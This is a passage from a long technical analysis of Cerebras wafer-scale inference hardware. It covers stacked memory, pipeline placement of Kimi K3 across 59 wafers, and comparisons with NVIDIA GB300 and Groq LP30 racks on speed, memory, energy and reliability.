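One layer of DRAM in a current HBM stack stores 3 GB on roughly 120 mm². At that density, a single layer covering the whole wafer would store about 1.1 TB, or 26 times as much as the SRAM, though the connections would use some of that area. An increase of that size is consistent with Cerebras's prediction that the CS-6 will need a tenth of the equipment to run a given model. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) infers that Cerebras would also cut back the SRAM to make room for more arithmetic.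 That would be a major change, because the wafer's speed comes from its SRAM, and DRAM would have to supply some of the data that the cores now read from their own memory.

Cerebras is considering hybrid bonding to attach the second wafer. A manufacturer polishes two wafers until they are almost perfectly flat and presses them together so that tiny copper pads on each one join directly, without solder. The wafers first touch at one point, and the contact spreads outwards in a "bond wave". If the wave stretches the silicon slightly or traps air, pads far from the starting point can fail to meet the matching pads on the other wafer.

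Manufacturers already bond wafers this way, but they then cut them into dies and throw away the bad ones. Cerebras has to keep the whole wafer, so its spare cores and wires would have to make up for bonding faults as well as defects. For this reason, Xie and colleagues doubt both the schedule and the feasibility, though they grant that Cerebras has solved comparable problems before. Heat is also a problem, because DRAM stores each bit as a small charge that leaks faster at higher temperatures, and the wafer underneath would give off tens of kilowatts.

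### A wafer that sends light

Cerebras is also working on a photonic wafer, which would carry data as light. In April 2025, Cerebras and the Canadian optical-link maker Ranovus won a $45 million contract from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to connect Cerebras's chips this way, according to Reuters' *Cerebras Systems, Ranovus win $45 million US military deal*.

Data would leave through the wafer's surface instead of its edge. Each field could send its data straight up, so it would no longer matter that all the fields are identical. The surface also offers much more room. To match the 40 TB/s of 27 Rubin packages, the wafer would have to send about 47 GB/s through each millimetre of its edge, or less than 1 GB/s through each square millimetre of its surface.

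Cerebras told Xie and colleagues that it wants the photonic wafer only for scientific computing. But when Cerebras won the contract, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, also mentioned "the largest scale AI workloads" (AIwire, 2025). He may have meant training, which moves far more data between chips than inference does. Cerebras's August roadmap doesn't include the photonic wafer, so it is probably further away than the DRAM.

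Bonding optical parts would be at least as hard as bonding DRAM. Optical parts work properly only within a narrow temperature range, and these would sit directly against a hot processor. Engineers would also have to align optical fibres with the wafer very precisely, which Xie and colleagues say they are still working out how to do for packages of ordinary size.

Both proposals also need the same space. Power enters through one face of the wafer and heat leaves through the other, so an added wafer would have to let through either thousands of amperes on the power side or the heat on the cooling side. On the cooling side, the fibres of a photonic wafer would also have to get past the cold plate.

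## How is a model served when it does not fit on one wafer?

Stacked memory has no release date, so for now Cerebras has to spread a large model over many wafers, each with 44 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 70B needs four wafers. The largest open models of 2026 have about forty times as many parameters and need dozens of wafers even at 4 bits per parameter.

### Why Cerebras splits models between layers

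Tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several chips, requires about 160 exchanges per token on Llama 3.1 70B, totaling 2.6 MB. Sending that much over a CS-3's external links would take 17 microseconds, while four wafers could do the token's arithmetic in 2.2 microseconds, so the links would limit the system to about an eighth of its capacity. The exchanges would also slow generation for a single user, because at 5 microseconds each they add 0.8 milliseconds to every token.

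Pipeline parallelism needs far fewer exchanges because each wafer holds whole layers, and a token moves to another wafer only when it reaches a layer stored there. On Llama 3.1 70B, each token makes four crossings instead of 160. Only the activations, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, travel between wafers. The weights and KV caches stay where they are.

That list is short. In Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it has 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB at 16 bits, which a CS-4 wafer can send in 0.05 microseconds. K3's later layers can also use results from much earlier ones, so a wafer may have to forward several such lists. Even nine would take only 0.4 microseconds.

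Expert parallelism, a third option for mixture-of-experts models, spreads the experts of one layer over several chips. Xie and colleagues think the CS-4's links are still too slow for this. Each token would have to travel to its experts and back in every layer, and the other wafers would have to wait for any wafer with popular experts. K3 has 92 layers with experts, so at 3 microseconds each way through a switch, the trips alone would take 0.55 milliseconds per token. Cerebras therefore keeps all the experts of a layer on the same wafer.

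### Fitting Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

Cerebras published a worked example for the model K3 in October 2026 (Chieng, 2026, *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*). It rounds K3's size to 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB for each of the model's 93 layers.

How many layers fit on a wafer depends on how they handle earlier text. In 24 of K3's layers, each token attends to every earlier token, so each of these layers needs a KV cache that grows with the conversation. "Full-attention layers" is a clearer name for them than Chieng's "dense layers", because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card uses "dense" for the one layer without experts.

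The other 69 layers use linear attention, which summarises the earlier text in a table that stays the same size however long the text gets. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a smaller model with a similar mix of layers, describes how the table is updated. For each new token, the layer looks up what the table already holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference. Older information gradually fades.

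| | Linear-attention layers | Full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 69 | 24 |
| Layers per wafer | 2 | 1 |
| Wafers | 35 | 24 |
| Memory left on each wafer | 12 GB | 28 GB |

The total is 59 wafers, or about 20 CS-4 racks.

The estimate of 16 GB per layer is slightly low. K3 does have 2.8 trillion parameters, but its 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every 32 parameters, and its attention weights and shared experts stay at higher precision. A typical layer therefore takes about 17 GB, so two still fit on a wafer.

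The order of the layers also affects how many wafers K3 needs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page, the full-attention layers are numbers 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 92, plus number 93. That puts the linear layers in groups of three, and only two fit on a wafer. If every wafer held only consecutive layers, K3 would need 70 wafers. To use only 59, Cerebras would have to pair the leftover layer from one group with a layer from the next. For example, layers 3 and 5 would share a wafer, with layer 4 on another, and each token would pass through the first wafer twice.

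### How many requests fit?

Each full-attention wafer has 28 GB left for KV caches. K3 compresses these heavily, using a method called multi-head latent attention (MLA). Instead of separate keys and values for each of its 96 attention heads, a layer stores one list of 576 numbers per token, a format that *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) also describes for related Kimi models. Chieng assumes 8 bits per number and 256,000 tokens per request, so one request needs

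256,000 × 576 bytes = 147 MB

on each full-attention wafer. Dividing 28 GB by 147 MB gives a limit of about 190 simultaneous requests. Having 24 such wafers doesn't raise the limit, because every request needs a cache on all of them.

The number of requests that fit depends heavily on their length. About 500 would fit at 96,300 tokens each, the length Xie and colleagues found typical of coding agents, but 46 would fit at K3's maximum of just over a million tokens.

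Chieng writes that linear layers need no room for a KV cache, but their tables take some space. K3's published dimensions imply about 1.6 million numbers per layer for each request, or 6 MB at 32 bits. For 190 requests and two layers, the tables need 2.4 GB, well within the 12 GB available.

Cerebras could use fewer wafers by leaving less room for caches. If the leftover linear layer shared a wafer with the full-attention layer after it, K3 would fit on 47 wafers, but most of the full-attention wafers would have only 12 GB for caches.

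| Arrangement | Wafers | Requests of 256,000 tokens | Requests per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers paired across groups | 59 | 190 | 3.2 |
| Consecutive layers, full-attention layers alone | 70 | 190 | 2.7 |
| Consecutive layers, most full-attention layers sharing | 47 | 81 | 1.7 |

Using fewer wafers turns out to be a poor saving, since the number of requests falls much faster than the amount of hardware.

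### The time between wafers

With direct links, a message takes about 2 microseconds to get from one CS-4 wafer to the next. Each token makes a full circuit, because the last wafer's output has to return to the first before the next token can start. With 59 wafers, the circuit takes 59 hops, or about 118 microseconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, each token has 1,000 microseconds, so the hops take up about 12% of the time. If some wafers hold layers from two groups, each token makes 70 hops and the share rises to 14%.

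That leaves roughly 9 microseconds for each of K3's 93 layers. At 2,000 tokens per second, the hops would take at least 24% of the time available for each token. On the older CS-3, where each hop takes 5 microseconds, they would take 30% even at 1,000 tokens per second.

The delay grows with the size of the model. This raises a question about the claim on Cerebras's product page that the CS-4 delivers more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, the weights of such a model would fill at least 568 wafers, and the hops between them would take 1.1 milliseconds. The system could complete fewer than 900 circuits of the wafers per second, even if the calculations took no time.

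The claim could still be true with speculative decoding, where one circuit can produce several tokens. Cerebras already used this technique for Kimi K2.6, an earlier trillion-parameter model. K3 has no built-in way to guess several tokens ahead, so Cerebras would need a separate, smaller model to make the guesses, which would also need memory.

### Keeping 59 wafers busy

If the system processed only one request at a time, each wafer would be busy less than 2% of the time. Cerebras avoids this by sending in other requests behind the first, so that while the third wafer works on one request, the second works on the next and the first on the one after that.

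If each circuit takes one millisecond, one request produces 1,000 tokens per second. With 59 requests spaced evenly around the circuit, each still gets 1,000 tokens per second, and the system produces 59,000 in total. This is an advantage over batching on a GPU, where each added user slows the others at least slightly.

Each stage of the pipeline can also process a small group of requests together, called a micro-batch. A request can be in only one stage at a time, because its next token can't start until the last one is finished. When the pipeline is full, every stage holds one micro-batch, so

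requests in flight = stages × micro-batch size

With 59 stages and micro-batches of three, 177 requests are in flight, close to the memory limit of 190. Larger micro-batches would need more cache than the wafers can hold. Batching also slows each user down, because a stage takes longer to process three requests than one.

Chieng writes that in practice Cerebras uses many more stages, each smaller than a layer. If each layer of K3 were split into two stages, the pipeline would have 186 stages, and micro-batches of one request would nearly fill the memory. Each wafer would then work on several requests at once, each in a different region.

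More requests in flight don't always mean more output, because the slowest stage limits the rate. Using MeshRT, the research system for running models on Cerebras wafers, He and colleagues could fit 14 stages of a small model on two wafers with micro-batches of two. Micro-batches of four needed regions four times as large, which left room for only five stages. Requests in flight fell from 28 to 20, and total output fell by about two thirds.

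Xie and colleagues are only partly right that the pipeline sacrifices the wafer's main strength. They argue that Cerebras built the wafer to serve small batches very quickly, whereas a pipeline of N stages needs at least N micro-batches to stay busy. Each stage can still work on one request at a time, so it still benefits from the fast memory. But the operator needs dozens of simultaneous customers for the same model, and memory for all their caches, before the hardware is fully used.

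### Why do real placements need more wafers?

Chieng's example leaves no memory for the program. On a GPU, many arithmetic units can read the same copy of a program. A wafer has no shared memory, so in MeshRT each core keeps a complete copy in its own 48 KB of memory. Every kilobyte of program therefore takes up 0.9 GB across the wafer.

He and colleagues give this as the reason their models needed more wafers than the size of the weights suggests.

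| Model | Approximate size of weights | Wafers needed for weights | Wafers in MeshRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 GB | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 GB | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 GB | 1 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64 GB | 2 | 8 |

For the two largest models, the researchers measured the components on two wafers and calculated how the full system would perform, instead of running the models on all those wafers.

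In the layout for gpt-oss-120b, weights fill only about 18% of the memory. At that rate, K3 would need nearly 190 wafers. Cerebras's own software evidently packs weights more densely, because it fits the 140 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 70B into the 176 GB of memory on four wafers. That leaves 10 KB per core for the program, the caches and everything else.

Even a 10 KB program on each core would take up 9 GB on every wafer serving K3. The full-attention wafers would then have 19 GB for caches instead of 28 GB, which would lower the limit from 190 requests to about 130. The linear wafers would have only 3 GB to spare. Chieng's figure of 59 wafers is therefore best taken as a minimum.

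### Changing the batch

Requests finish at different times, so an efficient system uses continuous batching, replacing each request as soon as it ends. On a GPU server, the host computer keeps a central list of requests and updates it after every step. On a wafer, each change would have to be communicated to 900,000 cores, and communicating with the host takes too long.

The simple solution is to keep the batch fixed until its longest answer is finished, but the slots of finished requests then keep producing useless results. With eight requests per batch, He and colleagues found that this wasted between 45% and 68% of the calculations, depending on the model and answer lengths.

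MeshRT sends changes to a micro-batch's requests along with the activations. When a request produces its last token, the final stage marks its place in the micro-batch as finished, using a note of a few bytes attached to about 4 KB of activations. When the note reaches the first stage, the cores there free the old request's cache and admit a new request from a queue that the host has filled in advance. They attach a new note, and each later stage updates its own list when the data arrives. The host doesn't have to intervene, and no message has to reach the whole wafer at once.

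### Sending tokens to experts

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to handle because the model selects a token's experts only when the token reaches an expert layer. MeshRT gives each expert or small group of experts its own region of cores, so several can work at the same time. Once the experts are selected, the cores have to set up a path to the right regions.

These paths share wires. If one core changes its route while a neighbour's data is still in transit, the data can be misrouted and leave cores waiting for each other forever. He et al. report that such faults rarely appear in simulation and emerge only on the full wafer. Running faster makes these faults more likely, because small messages leave a core's queue empty before its neighbours have finished sending.

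MeshRT sends a short message ahead of each token to name the chosen experts. Each core along the way reads it and sets its switch before the token arrives. The software works out all the possible paths beforehand, so the cores only have to choose among them.

The cores also have to wait until old data has arrived before they clear its routes. An allreduce, which sums values across a group of cores, ensures this without extra messages. No core can receive the total until every core in the group has contributed, so once a core has finished its part, the old data must have arrived. Sending tokens to a layer's experts and collecting the results doesn't provide the same guarantee, so MeshRT has the cores in that area exchange short marker messages.

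All of this happens within one wafer because MeshRT also splits models only between layers. A system that spread one layer's experts over several wafers would have to coordinate these changes across the slow external links.

### Do long contexts make it uneconomic?

Xie and colleagues argued in May 2026 that Cerebras can't serve large models economically to coding agents. Cerebras plans for an average request of 64,000 tokens, but the median in the researchers' own sample was about 96,300, and almost half of the requests exceeded 128,000, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted at the time. They therefore suspect that Cerebras's customers' requests look short because the service doesn't accept longer ones.

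Their example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In August they estimated that it needs about 20 wafers just to run with a million-token context, and about 40 to serve 256 requests. They also calculated that the price of 24 CS-3s would buy five racks of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with 20 TB of HBM per rack.

One such rack could hold K3 and the caches of about 4,700 requests of 256,000 tokens each, compared with 190 requests on 59 wafers. At Xie and colleagues' prices, the 59 CS-3s would cost as much as 12 racks.

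But comparing memory capacity overstates the GPUs' lead. A GPU rack couldn't answer 4,700 such requests quickly, because it would have to read all their caches for every token. Fast requests also free their memory sooner. A 10,000-token answer occupies a wafer's cache for 10 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second, but a GPU's for 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second. So wafers holding 190 requests at a time can produce as much text as GPUs holding 3,800 at the slower speed. According to *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* (Owen, 2026), Cerebras wants buyers to compare tokens per second per megawatt at equal speed, and to ignore the number of simultaneous requests.

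The better reply is that caches have shrunk. A request of 96,300 tokens needs 32 GB of cache on Llama 3.1 70B but 1.3 GB on K3, a far larger model. Linear attention removes the cache from three quarters of K3's layers, and MLA compresses it in the rest. Xie and colleagues concede much of this, writing that with compressed caches and enough simultaneous requests, Cerebras "might indeed look attractive even for large 1T+ models".

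Caches may shrink further. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes a 4-bit version of the compressed cache for GPUs. On K3, this version holds 47% to 49% more tokens than the 8-bit one. The same gain on the wafer would raise the limit from 190 requests to about 280.

Compression adds computation, which matters more for Cerebras than for NVIDIA. Each of the 96 heads in a K3 layer has to process the same compressed list, which takes about 2,200 calculations for each earlier token. With 256,000 earlier tokens, that is 53 billion calculations per layer, or over 300 per byte of cache. The wafer works best at about one calculation per byte. If 190 such requests each ran at 1,000 tokens per second, the full-attention wafers would spend at least 32% of their time on these calculations, even at 31 petaflops, the higher estimate of the WSE-3T's dense speed.

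Sparse attention, in which a layer attends only to the most relevant earlier tokens, would reduce that work. Moonshot AI adopted it in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the new model keeps the 69 linear layers and uses sparse attention in the other 24. But the system still has to store every earlier token, because any of them might become relevant later, so sparse attention saves arithmetic without raising the limit on requests.

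Cerebras has also begun to serve much larger models. When Xie and colleagues published their objection, the largest model on its public service had 355 billion parameters. Within a week, Cerebras announced that it was serving Kimi K2.6, the first open trillion-parameter model it had served in production, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*. By August, its wafers were also running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

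That shows wafers can serve large models, but not whether they can do so cheaply. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to 256,000 tokens on Cerebras, a quarter of its full context, to save memory.

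## How do systems built from smaller dies pursue the same speed?

Cerebras puts each layer of a model on a single wafer because so little data can leave the wafer. A smaller die holds less of the model, but its links to other dies can be much faster than the wafer's, which lets many dies work on the same layer for one user. Designers have tried this with racks of GPUs, racks of small chips that keep the model in SRAM, and tested dies assembled on a base the size of a wafer.

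### Seventy-two GPUs on one layer

NVIDIA's case for large dies resembles Cerebras's. In their Hot Chips slides on the Blackwell GPU, Tirumala and Wong (2024) explain that NVIDIA builds dies up to the reticle limit because communication within a die is the densest, fastest and most energy-efficient kind. NVIDIA says it goes beyond that limit by joining two dies with a 10 TB/s link, and that software treats the pair as a single GPU.

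That link carries about 5 TB/s each way across a seam at most 33 mm long. A line through the middle of the WSE-3 carries roughly 3 to 5.5 TB/s each way, though it is more than six times as long. Cutting silicon into dies therefore doesn't have to create a bandwidth bottleneck between adjacent dies.

Beyond the package, GPUs communicate through NVLink switches. NVIDIA lists 20 TB of HBM and a combined memory bandwidth of 576 TB/s for its GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell Ultra packages. Tensor parallelism lets one user benefit from all of that bandwidth, and the time per token is then roughly

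weights ÷ (number of GPUs × bandwidth of each) + exchanges × delay per exchange

Adding GPUs shrinks the first term but not the second. The table applies this to Llama 3.1 70B at 16-bit precision, with 160 exchanges per token and the full 8 TB/s from each GPU. The two exchange delays are assumptions.

| GPUs sharing each layer | Time to read weights | Tokens/s at 5 µs per exchange | Tokens/s at 1 µs per exchange |
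|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 57 | 57 |
| 8 | 2.2 ms | 335 | 426 |
| 24 | 0.73 ms | 650 | 1,130 |
| 72 | 0.24 ms | 960 | 2,480 |

With 72 GPUs instead of 8, the answer comes only 2.9 times as fast with the longer delay and 5.8 times as fast with the shorter one. NVIDIA calls the fixed part of the delay "first bit latency". Before any data moves, the system has to choose a link, synchronise its two ends and settle conflicts between chips that need the same link.

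In Rubin racks, the switches can do part of the adding, according to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture*. Each GPU can send its partial sums to the switches and get the total back, which reduces traffic between GPUs. The KV cache is also awkward to split across many GPUs. Llama 3.1 70B has only eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, so a system with more than eight GPUs must also divide the cache by position in the text or store copies.

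Expert parallelism pools bandwidth differently, by placing a layer's experts on different GPUs. If a token needs eight experts in a layer, each on its own GPU, those eight GPUs read weights for that user at once. The rack's other 64 GPUs have no expert to run for that token but can serve other users, so expert parallelism raises the rack's total output more than one person's speed. Every such layer also requires the GPUs to send each token's data to its experts and return the results. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, add that newer models choose from more experts, so each expert receives fewer tokens and its GPU does less computation per weight it reads.

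### Groq's small SRAM chips

NVIDIA now also sells a system that doesn't use HBM. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $20 billion to license the chip start-up Groq's technology and hire most of its team. Patel and colleagues think competition authorities would probably have blocked an outright takeover.

Groq's first chip had 230 MB of SRAM. Its second never reached the market because the links between chips couldn't run at the advertised speed. NVIDIA is selling the third, the LP30, which Samsung makes on a 4 nm process. It is a single die close to the reticle limit and needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. As Patel and colleagues point out, NVIDIA can therefore make it without using the TSMC capacity and HBM that its GPUs need.

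NVIDIA lists each chip as having 500 MB of SRAM, 150 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 96 links that each run at 112 gigabits per second. Xie and colleagues count 100 gigabits per second of useful data on each link, for a total of 1.2 TB/s in each direction per chip.

It takes 88 of these chips to match the 44 GB of memory on one WSE-3 wafer. If each chip measures about 800 mm², together they use roughly one and a half times as much silicon as the wafer. They have 13 PB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with the wafer's 21 PB/s, but their links provide a combined 106 TB/s or so each way, some 700 times the wafer's total.

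NVIDIA's LPX rack holds 256 LP30 chips and has almost as much SRAM as Cerebras's CS-4. The LPX figures come from NVIDIA's product page, and the link figures include both directions.

| | GB300 rack | LPX rack | CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 packages of two dies | 256 single dies | 3 wafers |
| Main memory for the model | 20 TB HBM | 128 GB SRAM | 132 GB SRAM |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 0.58 PB/s | 40 PB/s | 130 PB/s |
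| Links between processors | 130 TB/s | 640 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

The LP30 performs about 1.2 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, so its balance point is 8 calculations per byte. Decode for one user at 8-bit precision needs 2 calculations per byte, so about four users are enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The wafer needs only one user to do this, while a GPU needs hundreds.

### A schedule fixed to the clock cycle

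A system of 256 chips needs fast communication as well as fast memory, because the chips have to exchange results. Groq handles this by planning every exchange before the program starts. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked on the first-generation chip.

Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, assigns each calculation, memory read and transfer to a particular clock cycle. It also chooses the path for each piece of data, so two chips never try to use the same link at once. A Groq chip doesn't have to request data from another chip and wait for the reply, as chips normally do, because the sender's instructions already specify when to send it.

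This requires the chips to stay synchronized, even though each has its own clock. Every chip runs a small counter and regularly sends its value to its neighbours. In each linked pair, one chip adjusts its counter to match the other's, allowing for the signal's travel time. In 100,000 measurements on each of seven links, that time varied by fewer than 20 clock cycles. During long calculations, all the chips also pause briefly to correct any remaining drift.

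Resending data after a transmission error would disrupt the plan, so each message carries extra bits that let the receiver correct simple errors immediately.

This makes run times very regular. Abts and colleagues ran BERT-Large, an older language model, 24,240 times on four chips. Every run finished within 1,300 microseconds, and 99% finished within 1,225. The compiler had usually predicted the time to within 2%.

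On the LP30, the compiler also sends each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as it is ready, instead of waiting for the whole matrix multiplication to finish, so much of the communication can overlap with calculation.

Abts and colleagues give a delay of 0.72 microseconds per hop between chips, close to the 0.8 microseconds a message takes to cross the longer side of a WSE-3. Adding up results across 256 chips takes three hops, or about 2.2 microseconds. In a technical document, Groq puts the delay between any two of 264 chips at about 1.8 microseconds. The LP30's delays may be shorter. In the layout that Patel and colleagues expect for production, each chip links directly to the 15 others on its tray and to one chip on each of the 15 other trays. If those links join chips in matching positions, a message needs at most two hops to reach any chip in the rack.

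The first-generation delay allows a rough estimate of speed. At 8-bit precision, Llama 3.1 70B takes up 70 GB, and an LPX rack could read all of it in under 2 microseconds. But if all 256 chips shared every layer, the 160 exchanges would take about 350 microseconds. Smaller groups would be faster. If each group of eight directly connected chips held four layers, the model would need 160 chips. Reading the weights would take about 58 microseconds per token, the exchanges 116, and passing results from group to group 14. The system would then produce a little over 5,000 tokens per second, before counting arithmetic and the time to transmit the data itself. The ceiling for four wafers was about 6,000 at 16-bit precision, without any communication, so Groq's design can plausibly come close to wafer speed on a model of this size.

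The weakness of a fixed schedule is that the compiler can't predict when users will send requests or which experts a token will use. He et al. argue that systems with precompiled schedules have to restrict features that depend on this information, support them poorly, or prepare many versions of the program. This criticism also applies to earlier software for Cerebras's wafer.

### How does NVIDIA use the chips?

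Memory capacity limits what an LPX rack can do alone. ServeTheHome reports that the LP30 doesn't support number formats below 8 bits. At 8 bits, Kimi K3 would need 22 racks, or about 5,600 chips, just to hold its weights. The LP35, due in 2027, adds NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which would cut that to about 13 racks. Patel and colleagues don't consider a Groq system economical on its own for serving tokens at scale, although customers may pay well for its speed.

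NVIDIA therefore sells the LPX as an addition to its Rubin racks and describes three ways to divide the work. In one, the GPUs process the prompt and pass the KV cache to the LPX, which does all the decoding. In another, which uses speculative decoding, the LPX drafts tokens and the GPUs check them.

The third arrangement splits every decoding step between GPUs, which keep the KV caches and compute attention, and LP30s, which hold the feed-forward blocks. These blocks include the experts and make up most of a large model's weights. They perform the same calculation on every token, which suits a fixed schedule. Moving them out of HBM leaves the GPUs more room for caches.

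While the LP30s work on one group of requests, the GPUs can compute attention for another, and then they swap groups. This keeps both busy, but each token's data still has to travel to the other rack and back for every full-attention layer. If a round trip took 10 microseconds, K3's 24 such layers would add 0.24 milliseconds per token. A model with 80 such layers would add 0.8 milliseconds, which would limit it to at most 1,250 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

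NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that the LPX was in full production and that Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt it. Groq, which still runs its own cloud service, plans to deploy the racks too.

### Tested dies on a wafer-sized base

Among designs that use separate dies, TSMC's System-on-Wafer is the closest to Cerebras's. TSMC tests finished dies, sets the good ones side by side in a moulded disc, and builds layers of fine wiring across the whole disc to connect them. Unlike the fields on Cerebras's wafer, the dies don't have to be identical.

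Tesla used this method for Dojo, a computer for training its driving software. Each Dojo "training tile", which Tesla presented in 2021, joined 25 dies of 645 mm², with a total area about a third of the WSE-3's. The tile had 11 GB of SRAM, could perform 9 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic and used about 15 kW.

A Tesla tile could send 36 TB/s across its four edges, over a hundred times what a CS-3 can. Tesla's dies were identical, each with link circuits on all four sides. These circuits connected neighbouring dies inside the tile and connected the tile to the outside at its rim. On a Cerebras wafer, most copies of such circuits would not be needed to connect neighbouring fields, because plain wires already join them.

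Dojo worked, but Tesla disbanded the team in August 2025, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, called the planned second version "an evolutionary dead end". Musk didn't want to divide Tesla's engineers between two different chip designs, so we can infer little about the packaging from the decision. In January 2026 he said that work on a third version would resume. TSMC said in 2024 that its first System-on-Wafer was in production and that a version with HBM would be ready in 2027.

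Assembly yield is harder to maintain with more parts. If each part attaches correctly 99.8% of the time, as TSMC's figures for its largest interposer packages imply, 25 dies all attach correctly 95% of the time. With 100 parts, that falls to 82%, and each failure could waste a disc full of good dies. Cerebras avoids this risk because it never separates the dies on its wafer.

### The energy to move a bit

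Keeping data on the silicon saves energy, but only over short distances. The table gives typical engineering values, except for NVIDIA's published figure for NVLink-C2C, the link between its central processors and its GPUs. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Movement | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|
| On-chip wire, per millimetre | about 0.1 |
| NVLink-C2C | 1.3 |
| Reading from HBM | about 4 |
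| Electrical link between boards | about 5 |

A core on the WSE-3 is about 0.23 mm wide, so the wire to the next core uses about 0.02 picojoules per bit. If the wafer can run its whole mesh at Cerebras's rated 26.7 PB/s within its 25 kW, each step from core to core, including the router, uses less than 0.12 picojoules per bit. But a bit that crosses the whole wafer travels 21.5 cm and uses about 20 picojoules, more than it would use on two links through an NVLink switch, not counting the switch's own power.

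When serving models, the links' energy use matters less than the memory's. Reading Llama 3.1 70B's 140 GB of weights from HBM takes about 4.5 joules. Exchanging data to split one token's work across 72 GPUs takes about 0.015 joules if the switches sum the partial results. Reading the weights from the wafer's SRAM takes at most 0.17 joules, by the same reasoning as for the mesh.

SRAM therefore saves a lot of energy when a system serves one user at a time, whether the SRAM is on a wafer or on 256 small chips. Batching removes much of that advantage. With forty users, a GPU uses only 0.11 joules per token to read weights, although it still has to read each user's cache.

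### Adding memory

GPU makers can add HBM, but Groq's design has to extend its memory in other ways. The LPX rack has 12 TB of DDR5 memory, which can hold KV caches but is far slower than the SRAM.

NVIDIA plans to stack memory directly on the LP40, due in 2028, but SemiAnalysis has published differing accounts of the type of memory. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues wrote that it would be DRAM from SK Hynix, only slightly slower than SRAM. In May, Xie and colleagues wrote that it would be additional SRAM. DRAM would add much more capacity than SRAM.

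Either way, stacking is less risky for NVIDIA than for Cerebras, because a failed bond would ruin one die instead of a whole wafer.

### What happens when a part fails in service?

A system of small dies has more parts that can fail, but each failure takes out less hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about one a month. HBM faults, which SRAM-only systems don't have, caused 72 of the 419 interruptions.

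NVIDIA has made its newer racks easier to repair. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that a single tray of GPUs in the GB300 took about 100 minutes to assemble, and that every cable in it could fail. Rubin trays have no internal cables, and NVIDIA says technicians can assemble and service them 18 times faster. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that racks can also keep running while someone removes a switch tray. If a GPU fails, it still interrupts any model spread across it, because its share of the weights and caches is lost. The operator has to load those weights onto another GPU and recompute the missing caches.

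A fixed schedule makes failures harder to work around, since every chip has an assigned task in every cycle. Groq's first-generation system kept a spare group of eight chips running in each rack. If a chip reported an error it couldn't correct, the software repeated the calculation. If the fault persisted, the software could switch to the spare group, which had equivalent connections because the network is symmetrical. One spare group in nine took up 11% of the chips, more than the 7% of cores that Cerebras leaves unused. Sharing one spare among 33 groups reduced the share of spare chips to 3%.

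A faulty die could not be removed from a Dojo tile, so Tesla developed a test that found faulty cores while the machine was in use. Operators could then disable those cores and keep the tile.

Cerebras can likewise route around a dead core, but a coolant leak or a failed power converter could stop the whole wafer. If that wafer were one of the 59 serving K3, the pipeline would stop. A spare wafer could receive the missing weights in less than a second at full link speed. Recomputing the lost caches would probably take longer, because up to 190 requests could each have 256,000 tokens to process again.

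## What do measurements show about speed and throughput?

Measurements show that Cerebras's wafers answer a single user several times faster than GPUs. Their total throughput across all users is much less certain, because independent testers time individual requests to Cerebras's service and don't load its machines to capacity. The most detailed throughput figures come from the researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research who built WaferLLM and MeshRT.

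### WaferLLM and a single request

WaferLLM compares the earlier system, which ran on the WSE-2, with an A100 running vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. At 16-bit precision, the WSE-2 generated 2,700 tokens per second for one request on Llama 3 8B and 840 on Qwen2-72B. The Qwen2-72B figure is partly extrapolated because the model needs about 144 GB and the wafer had 40 GB, so the researchers ran only some of the model's layers.

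The wafer generated text 39 times as fast as the GPU but was only 1.7 times as energy-efficient, so it must have used about 23 times as much power. That is roughly the usual ratio of one wafer's power use to one GPU's. The test ran only one request at a time, so it measures the wafer's speed for one user but provides very little evidence of its value to an operator serving many users.

WaferLLM was poorly suited to serving many users. When the researchers later ran it on the WSE-3 with gpt-oss-120b, one user received 1,742 tokens per second, but eight wafers produced only 2,843 in total. With MeshRT, which keeps many requests moving through the wafers at once, one user received 1,647 tokens per second and the highest total was 158,701, about 56 times WaferLLM's total. Most of the gain came from pipelining, which multiplied output by 5.5 to 30, depending on the model. Immediately replacing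 finished requests multiplied it by a further 1.6 to 1.7.

### MeshRT: one wafer against twenty GPUs

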